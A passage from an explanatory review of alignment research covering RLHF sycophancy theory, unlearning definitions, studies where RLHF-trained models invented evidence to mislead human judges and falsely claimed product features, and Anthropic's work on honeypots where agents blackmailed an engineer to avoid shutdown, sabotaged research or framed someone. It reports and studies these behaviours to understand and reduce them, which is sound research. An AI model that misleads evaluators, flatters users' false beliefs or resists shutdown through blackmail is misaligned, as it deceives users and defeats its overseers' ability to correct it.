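- Weight of corrections: 0.7 × exp(2 × 0.5) ≈ 1.903
- New chance of agreeing: 2.217 / (2.217 + 1.903) ≈ 0.54

The agreement rate rises from 30% to about 54%. If corrections earn 1.0 and agreement earns 0.5, the rate instead falls to about 14%. The algorithm is the same in both cases, and the developer may well have intended the same honest model.

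The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the base model is equally likely to agree or not, and close to zero when it almost always does one or the other. With the original rewards, a base model that agreed only 2% of the time would agree about 5% of the time after training. So the theory predicts the largest changes on questions where the model's knowledge is unreliable, and a user is also likely to need correcting on those questions.

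Under weak optimization (small β), developers can check for this problem by comparing the average rewards of the two groups. Under stronger optimization, the exponential gives great weight to a few very high rewards, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this reverses the direction of change. In a version with invented numbers, every correction earns a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the other 10%, perhaps the most charmingly written, earn 3. The average reward is then 1 for corrections and 0.3 for agreeing answers. Starting again from 30% agreement, training with β at 0.5 lowers agreement to 26%, but training with β at 2 raises it to 71%. A developer who compared average rewards and then tried a short training run would not have detected the problem.

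### From raters' choices to rewards

The usual way to fit a reward model to raters' choices, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

Under this formula, the example's gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time. This fairly mild preference was enough to move the model from correcting most false beliefs to endorsing most of them.

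Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can produce such a gap. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins each of these comparisons and average them. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing answers minus the mean reward of corrections. The average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so bad that they lose 99% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so weak optimization would reduce agreement.

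There is some evidence that raters favour answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. But raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal, and no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

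Raters might lean this way because they share the user's misconception, or because agreement feels supportive even when they don't share it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, since that person is especially likely to share the belief expressed in it. The general argument doesn't depend on why raters lean this way, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same logic to biases that arise from changes in the raters' state.

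### Measuring the tilt

The theory doesn't establish how often real reward models favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues tested this by adding pressure from the user to quiz questions with known answers. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, for instance that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and said they were unsure. In others the user challenged an answer the model had already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

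The average reward was higher for agreement than for correction on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On this large share, training rewards an error that could be detected with an answer key. The share was similar for all three reward models, so greater size did not obviously help, at least within this range. Correction earned the higher average reward on the majority of prompts, where the theory predicts that optimization makes the model less sycophantic. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on how large the changes are in each group.

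The team then tested whether the sign of the tilt predicted the direction of change. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimization. As N grew, agreement with false beliefs increased on the prompts where the tilt favoured agreement and decreased on the others. This result was likely, because the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the answers, but it was not guaranteed, because the tilt came from one model's answers and the selection used a second model's. The second model was also more sycophantic after full RLHF than before it, which fits the theory but is a single comparison.

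The team instructed the model to support the user's view in one set of answers and to put accuracy first in the other, so the answers may have differed in warmth or confidence as well as in agreement. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a preference for an encouraging style. The reward models tested were also small and public, and leading developers' reward models may behave differently.

Earlier results from Anthropic are about as mixed as the theory predicts. Sharma and colleagues found that selecting answers with the reward model used for Claude 2 reduced two forms of sycophancy, but some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so RLHF was not the only source.

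The derivation makes idealized assumptions: unlimited comparison data, a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. In practice, reward models learn from finite data and make errors, and training stops short of the optimum. Shapira and colleagues show that the link from raters to rewards still holds when the reward model makes small errors. For example, if every relevant preference probability lies between 10% and 90% and the reward model is off by 2 percentage points on average, any average log-odds above about 0.22 still guarantees a reward gap in favour of agreement. The 0.5 in the worked example is well above that threshold. They offer no similar guarantee for training that misses the optimum.

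Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty to subtract from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In their worked example, a penalty of 0.5 would hold agreement at 30%, and they prove that a penalty of this form disturbs the rest of the training as little as possible. A reader could still mistake this proof for evidence that the technique works in practice. The proof assumes a detector that can tell when an answer endorses a false belief, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty.

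### Three meanings of unlearning

People broadly agree on what it would mean for a model trained with RLHF to answer a factual question truthfully, but they define unlearning in different ways, so an unlearning method can succeed completely by one definition and fail by another.

The oldest definition of unlearning comes from privacy. Someone asks a company to delete their data, and the company wants a model that behaves as if it had never trained on those data. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues for restricting the term to this meaning. Its formal definition requires the unlearned model to be indistinguishable, within a stated tolerance, from a model trained from scratch on the full training set minus the data to be forgotten. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, also treats the retrained model as the ideal.

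Another definition says unlearning succeeds if the model no longer outputs the material. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls this suppression, distinguishes it from removal, and observes that most unlearning methods for generative AI attempt only suppression. The strictest definition for preventing misuse requires that nobody can get the capability back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) measures this by retraining the unlearned model on the forgotten material in several ways and recording the highest score any attempt produces.

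Some hypothetical models show how far apart these definitions are.

| Model | As if never trained on the data? | Does not output it? | Cannot be recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the data, though other documents contain the same facts | Yes | No | No |
| Original model behind a perfect output filter | No | Yes | No, if someone obtains the weights |
| Original model with further training to refuse or answer with nonsense | No | Yes, on prompts like those in training | Unknown without an attempt |
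| Retrained without the data or anything that implies them | Yes | Yes, unless the user supplies them | Only until someone teaches it again |

Bogen and colleagues give a real example of the first row. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because the training set included people's holiday photographs of him. The problem is worse for dangerous knowledge. A high school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but few people would want a model that knew no high school chemistry. No collection of documents corresponds neatly to "how to make a toxic molecule", so somebody has to decide which knowledge to treat as dangerous.

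Users can also put facts that a model has lost into a prompt, and the model may then reason about them as well as it did before. Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark that accompanied RMU, do not check for this.

The ideal solution to RMU's objective differs from a model retrained without the hazardous data. A model trained without any virology would not have learned to produce the large, meaningless activations that RMU trains for. It would probably answer questions about viruses with plausible guesses, some of them right, rather than with gibberish. Yoon and colleagues therefore class methods of this kind as obfuscation and say that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability. A lower WMDP score is not always better by the retraining definition, because the retrained model would get some answers right using what it learned from other sources.

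This matters less if suppression is enough. Yoon and colleagues accept that suppression is often enough to control what a deployed system tells its users, and Bogen and colleagues think it is what many policymakers want. A company that keeps its model's weights private can combine suppression with filters and monitoring. For a model that anyone can download, the relevant definition is the one based on whether the knowledge can be recovered, and researchers have often recovered knowledge that methods like RMU appeared to remove.

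### Proofs about the retraining standard

The unlearning methods that need the least computation use only the data to be forgotten, and they may be unable to meet even the clearest of these definitions. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) consider two linear models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. The models end up with slightly different parameters, and when the same unlearning procedure of this kind runs on each, the difference between their predictions eventually grows exponentially with the number of steps. Both are supposed to end up matching one retrained model, so at least one of them must fail when their predictions diverge.

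The proof covers only linear models, but Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in language models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned one dataset. The loss of accuracy on school math problems varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. Unlearning was usually slowest when the dataset to be forgotten had come last. Someone who knew the method and the data but not the training order could not have predicted the outcome. The result doesn't extend to methods, such as RMU, that also use data the model should retain.

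In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed that training with and without particular data can lead to practically the same parameters, because different batches of examples can produce almost the same update. Inspecting a model's parameters therefore cannot prove that it has unlearned the data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can support a claim to have unlearned someone's data only by showing which procedure it followed.

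Design establishes the effect in one unusual case. If a company deletes a person's records and retrains from scratch, and an auditor confirms that it did so, those records did not influence the new model. The claim is about the model's history, so no test of its behaviour is necessary. The same reasoning does not work for claims about what the model can do, which is what matters for weapons knowledge.

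### Direction without size

One worked case is enough to refute the claim that training on human preferences must make a model more truthful, and the formula also indicates where to look for failures. But the size of the effect depends on quantities that must be measured, and recent measurements suggest it can be small.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human comparisons and separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected judgments from five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement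 with true claims. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one, so the direction of the preference can change with the raters and their instructions.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from explicit rules or AI systems could avoid inheriting human raters' biases. That would favour constitutional training, but AI judges can have biases of their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring rubrics for 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on these rubrics, and others on rubrics favouring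 the opposite of each value. In all 20 pairs, the model trained to emphasize the value showed more inappropriate agreement, as the theory predicts. The average difference was 2.95 percentage points (39.88% against 36.93%), although the team had chosen the values to make it large. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

A model's sycophancy after training depends as much on its starting rate as on the reward. In a separate test of 14 models already in use, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 47.88%. As a rough illustration, the reward gap and β from the worked example would raise the lowest of these rates to about 0.5% and the highest to about 71%. To predict the sycophancy of a deployed model, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, an outsider would need its base rate, its reward gaps and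 the strength of its training. Without those numbers, the practical option is to test the finished model on questions with known answers.

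## Checking human approval against an answer key

With an answer key, a set of known correct answers, researchers can check a model's human judges as well as the model itself. The first evaluations of RLHF mostly lacked a key, so they could show that people approved of the trained model's answers but not that the answers were right. With a key, researchers can see whether approval and correctness rise together.

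### Approval and correctness after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this check in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguished three rewards. The true reward is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer. The human reward is the verdict of one person working under a time limit. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that verdict, usually a reward model, used because having a person judge every answer in training would cost too much. RLHF directly raises only the training reward. The team suspected that the training reward reproduces the weaknesses of human judgment, so a model that learns to exploit it may also learn to fool people.

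The first of their two tasks came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The team kept two options for each question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had established the right answers. The second task came from APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's unit tests (34 on average), each of which runs the program on a given input and checks the output.

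The reading model was Llama 2 and the programming model was DeepSeek-Coder, each with 7 billion parameters. For reading, the team tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about reading questions, and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so it watched how its evaluators worked. They typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the team rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

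Thirty-five freelancers, all native English speakers, judged the reading answers, and 10 students with Python experience judged the programming answers. They were the better performers among 65 recruits, and the team paid them more for correct verdicts. The reading judges had 3 minutes per question and could see the passage, while the programming judges had 10 minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Each group judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

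| Setup | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of right and wrong answers cannot explain the increase.

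A coin toss would have an error rate of 50%, so the evaluators in the first row ended up doing worse than chance. In the second row, about half of the model's answers were right both before and after training. When half the answers are right, the gap between how often people approve right answers and how often they approve wrong ones is:

gap = 1 − 2 × error rate

By this rough calculation, the gap shrank from about 18 percentage points to about 4. After training, a person's approval gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct.

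### How the models persuaded people

On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was often irrelevant, and some arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more plausible. On a question about funding for open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong option with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The model also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which is harder to catch because the quotations are accurate.

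After RLHF, the model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators found them hard to read and relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find. The model was trained to pass the two easiest tests, so this is roughly what one would expect.

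Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the evaluators in the three setups, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they were not trying less hard. When the team trained models directly on the true reward, correctness improved and approval of wrong answers rose much less. The problem therefore probably came from the training reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

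### Small models, hurried judges and weak rewards

The study's most obvious weakness is that its models are small. On questions where guessing gives 50%, the reading model trained with the general reward scored about 52% before RLHF and about 50% after. A model that can't answer the questions can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively. A more capable model could also raise it by answering correctly more often, though it might argue more persuasively too, and the experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

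The judges also had only 3 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around a quarter of an hour. The time limit was the same before and after training, so it does not explain the change by itself, but people with more time would probably have caught more of the invented evidence. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time or the judges' skill. They note that people who supply preference votes online may spend only a minute on each, which makes 3 minutes seem less unfair.

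The programming reward was also weak, and it was not actual human feedback. A developer with 34 tests would use all of them, as the team did in its comparison with the true reward, so the result is more relevant to work where nobody has a complete set of tests.

### A re-examination of the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had set out to build on the study, raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, using the original code, and reproduced the main training pattern, in which the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions. The published model from before RLHF already chose B 88.5% of the time.

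They traced this to missing information. The code cut each story to 482 tokens before giving it to the model being trained. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the question, and it classified some 86 to 88% as insufficient. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but the paper does not discuss the omission.

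Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. To do this, they switched to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and they also had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounted for most of the gain. Even with the shortened story, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, which suggests that the original pattern also depended on the older model or on the prompts.

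Wen and colleagues defended the missing passage as part of the design, arguing that real judges cannot read a long text for every answer and that judges in an earlier experiment had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those earlier judges had other help in working out whether an argument was correct. The critics seem to have the stronger argument, because a person with 3 minutes and the passage can at least look up a suspicious quotation, which a reward model without the passage cannot do. The shortened stories are even harder to defend as realistic, because they limited the model being trained, and the judges' lack of time does not justify that.

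The re-examination has large gaps. It corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. Its model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody checked whether people found those errors more convincing than before. Some of the rise in accuracy may also come from the model learning to finish answers in the required format, since its starting score was no better than guessing. For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions short and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they did not rerun the experiment with corrections. Because most problem descriptions were intact, these flaws seem less likely to explain the whole programming result.

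The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original title suggests. Whatever one thinks of the code, the human judgments establish that people's approval can rise substantially without any gain in correctness when the training reward has no access to the truth. They don't establish that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Wen and colleagues intended to study a standard training process, unlike earlier work that made models misleading on purpose, and anyone who cites the reading result as a finding about standard RLHF is relying on that intention. Inferring results from design intent can mislead people about a technique's failures as well as its successes.

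### Customers who learn the outcome later

Another set of experiments avoids the problem of the shortened stories. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a shop where an assistant could see each product's features but the customer could not. A customer who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, had to ask whether a model had it. They scored the customer's actual benefit as −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for getting the feature at the lowest price.

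The researchers trained two shopping assistants, both based on an 8-billion-parameter model, with a larger language model playing the customer. The larger model rated one assistant straight after the conversation, as raters usually do in RLHF, and rated the other after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of the two assistants.

| When the simulated customer gave feedback | Satisfaction after the chat (1 to 5) | Satisfaction once people knew the outcome | Actual benefit | Regret rate |
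|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After seeing a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Anyone who had collected only the data in the first column would have judged the two assistants equally good. But shoppers who used the first assistant would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

No shoppers used the pre-RLHF assistant, so the human study can't show how much RLHF changed. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) supplied a comparison from the same simulated shop. When the product information stated that a feature was missing, the model claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the information did not mention the feature, the model made the same claim 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. Separate multiple-choice questions suggested that the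 model had mostly stopped reporting the facts faithfully, rather than become much more confused about them.

This is good evidence against the general claim that RLHF makes models honest. The relevant facts were in the prompt, so the model could have told the truth. But an AI supplied all the training feedback, the models were small, and the researchers developed the alternative method that did better. The damage also seems to have been mostly confined to the shop task, since the shop training changed the model's average score on a general hallucination test only from 0.44 to 0.43.

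In both lines of work, the training judge could not see the information that would have exposed the error. Shapira and colleagues' theorem also gives reason to expect such errors, because what RLHF amplifies depends on what the judge rewards. This pattern is also consistent with InstructGPT's lower rate of invented material on tasks such as summarizing, where the labelers could check the source text.

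### New inputs and harder instructions

RLHF's other main promise, that it makes models more useful, has better support. Before 2023, researchers had mostly tested RLHF models on the same kinds of input used in training. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested 7-billion-parameter models on unfamiliar kinds. They gave news articles to models trained to summarize Reddit posts. They also gave models trained on machine-written instructions two new sets of instructions, one from a mixture of public sources and a harder one whose instructions contained several steps, often building on each other. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer.

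The RLHF models beat models that had only learned to imitate example answers, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This confirms RLHF's advantage, because neither the judge nor the new inputs came from the training. It is less clear whether RLHF generalizes better in the stricter sense of losing less performance on new inputs. Compared with familiar inputs, performance dropped by about the same amount for both kinds of model on news articles and the public instructions. The RLHF model's performance dropped much less only on the multi-step instructions.

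For summaries, having the reward model pick the best of 16 answers from the imitation-trained model worked even better than RLHF. So some of the improvement comes from the reward model, and RLHF is partly a way to get the same benefit with less compute once the model is in use.

GPT-4's preferences are not an answer key, and RLHF models tend to write longer answers, so a judge biased toward length would rate them higher. Still, approval is a much better measure here than in the reading task, because a judge can usually tell whether an answer carries out all three steps of an instruction without needing to see a hidden passage.

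RLHF also reduced variety. When Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries of the same post, the RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in wording and, by one measure, in meaning. Shypula et al. (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found that training on preferences reduces variety in sentence form but preserves variety in content, so the loss may matter less than it first seemed.

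Recent theory gives some reason to expect gains in reward to carry over beyond the training data. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the generalization error that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so four times as much data halves the bound. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features well enough. The bound concerns only the reward, so if convincing mistakes earn high reward, they will carry over too.

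### Which promises held up

Of the three qualities RLHF was meant to give models, helpfulness is the best confirmed, if it means doing what the user asked in a way the user can see. The evidence comes from new judges, new inputs and at least one much harder format, and it agrees with what InstructGPT's labelers reported.

After training on general human preferences, accuracy against an answer key rose only when the model and the reward model both had access to the full story. Without that access, training increased approval but did not change correctness, and in the simulated shop it made false claims far more common. A developer who claims that RLHF made a model more truthful therefore has to show that the raters could have recognized a false answer, or else score the finished model against a key. Calibration needs a separate check. According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), models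 often assign well-calibrated probabilities before RLHF but may lose this ability afterwards, so an answer's stated probability may be a worse guide to whether it is right.

Harmlessness has the most mixed record. InstructGPT's first results on toxicity and bias were uneven, and later results on bias were no better. *Aligning to What* (Barnhart et al., 2024) applied three preference-training methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested it for open and covert bias against African Americans. In most cases, the training left both kinds of bias roughly unchanged or made them worse. Covert bias is hard for a rater to see in a single answer, so a reward based on single answers is unlikely to correct it.

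## Testing constitutional training in situations it did not cover

Anthropic's 2022 experiments showed that constitutional training made models less harmful, but the test prompts were much like those used in training. A model could do well on such prompts by learning what good answers usually look like, and it could state the principles without acting on them. To find out whether the model's behaviour follows the principles, researchers need a held-out test, which puts it in situations unlike those used in training.

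*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reports on a model that could explain its principles but usually did not follow them. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. They trained a large open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on about 190 million tokens of documents describing a charter for choosing crews, whose rules never mention cost. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 worked assignments in which the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest. When the charter favoured a more expensive crew in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the worked assignments with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. Yet in conversation, both versions of the model showed about the same knowledge of the charter and were about as likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit, so only asking the model about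 its principles would not have revealed the change.

### From chat to action

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by sending emails or running code. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that a model's answers to questions are weak evidence of how an agent built on it will behave. Test questions are short and usually spell out the moral problem, whereas an agent has to notice the problem among emails, files and chat messages. The questions often come with a few possible answers, but an agent has to put together its own sequence of actions, each of which may look harmless. The agent also responds to feedback over many steps, and its software gives it a memory and prompts it to plan.

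Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make the same argument about training, because the standard forms of RLHF and constitutional training reward single text answers to short prompts. They cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents, without any jailbreak. In another experiment, RLHF made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They call this evidence preliminary and say it is unclear how large the gap between chat and agentic behavior usually is.

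In fictional scenarios that researchers published in 2025, models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause and tested several remedies in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered three explanations: Anthropic's alignment training had rewarded the behaviour by accident, training for other skills had produced it as a side effect, or the alignment training had left a gap. They now think the gap is largely responsible. The vast majority of the alignment training was chat without tools, which was good enough while people used Claude mainly for chat. In situations the training didn't cover, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people.

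Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation because it suggests that the training attached good behaviour partly to the name. Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model's behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning caused the misbehaviour. But they used only training environments aimed at harmlessness, so this result is weak evidence about the side effects of training for other skills.

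### Training on the test and training on something else

The main test measured the average misalignment rate across three scenarios in which an agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because they offer the model bait. In their first attempt to lower the rate, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate many similar scenarios and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the bait. Although this training closely resembled the test, the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

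They then generated new answers under extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant declined the bait, as it had in the first dataset, but discussed its ethical reasons more. Training on these answers lowered the rate to about 3%.

In the next dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asked Claude for advice. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number and suggests ways to speed up the approvals. For each conversation, Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant section of the constitution.

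| Further training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of data | Misalignment rate on the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with misbehaviour filtered out | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
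| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | Not given | 19% |

The last row is better evidence that the constitution helps than the 2022 experiments, where the number of principles made no significant difference. But leaving out the rewrite also removes a careful second draft, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the constitution's text.

On the honeypots, the advice dataset did as well as a scenario dataset 28 times its size. The difference between them appeared on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much broader range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment there. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial scenarios, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations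 far from that training, however, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the newer methods. (The two models differ in other ways too, so the training data may not explain all of this.)

Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on something close to the test is risky as well as ineffective. It removes the symptom that would have alerted the developer to a wider problem, but leaves most of the problem in place. A developer that reported only Sonnet 4.5's very low blackmail rate would still have been relying on the training's design as evidence that it had fixed the wider problem.

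However, the advice data were less independent of the test than they look. The researchers began generating them by describing the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action in its own interests, and asking Claude for relevant principles from the constitution. So the data had a different format from the honeypots but targeted the same fault. The team also compared many datasets on the same three scenarios, and choosing the best scorer may have exaggerated its advantage. The result on the broader assessment is therefore more convincing than the 1% figure, although the published comparison uses an older version of that assessment.

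### Documents and stories about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach the constitution more directly. They started with a base model, trained only to predict text, and trained it further on AI-written documents about the constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. They mixed in fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then gave the model a small amount of general chat training. The model chose blackmail 65% of the time without the documents and stories, and 19% of the time with them. Both rates are higher than those in the table, probably because these models had received much less training than a finished Claude, and because this test covers only blackmail.

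The blackmail scenario was a fully held-out test because the constitution does not describe it, the stories were not written about it, and reading documents is very unlike operating an email account. In a smaller model, the improvement also persisted after a further round of reinforcement learning. But a model that blackmails someone in one run out of five is not following its constitution reliably.

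Kutasov and colleagues worried that the model might memorize the constitution without applying it. Across their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also gave more fitting answers to open-ended questions and chose blackmail less often. This is encouraging, but many of these models were trained on different numbers of documents, which could have improved recall and behaviour separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. This gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers take it as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the character in the documents.

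Another finding bears on the gap between chat and agents. The team added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of its chat-based training environments. Although the model never needed the tools and a person was always present in the conversation, the model improved on the honeypots at a slightly but significantly faster rate. Variety in training seems to help even when the added material is irrelevant to the task.

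Anthropic wrote the constitution, generated the data, trained the models and ran the tests, so these results still need outside confirmation. Kutasov and colleagues call for replication at other laboratories. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the honeypots, but they say this reflects the current tests and does not guarantee safety. They cannot rule out scenarios in which the model would take catastrophic action on its own. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and they don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

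### Models judged by their developers' own rules

In an earlier outside study, *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined ordinary chat answers. They proposed that, at minimum, a model should satisfy its developer's published specification when another copy of the developer's model is the judge. They split three developers' specifications into 118 statements, such as one about being "rationally optimistic", and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write prompts to test each statement. They then selected 20 prompts per statement, collected the models' answers, and asked the judge whether each answer complied.

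Anthropic's models complied about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers, so these figures don't estimate how often the models break their rules in normal use. Google's figure is especially hard to interpret because it measures compliance with rules that Google's researchers wrote for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot. The developers of the later Gemini models may not have intended them to follow those rules.

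Some of the failures came from the rules. Under OpenAI's specification, the model should try to prevent imminent harm, but it should also give only generic advice and disclaim any expertise. When a prompt described an emergency, several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them down. Almost anyone would prefer those answers to ones that followed the rule. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the specification and warn that training on such judgments could push models toward the wrong goal. If a judge applied the rule literally, a model would raise its compliance score by withholding first aid instructions.

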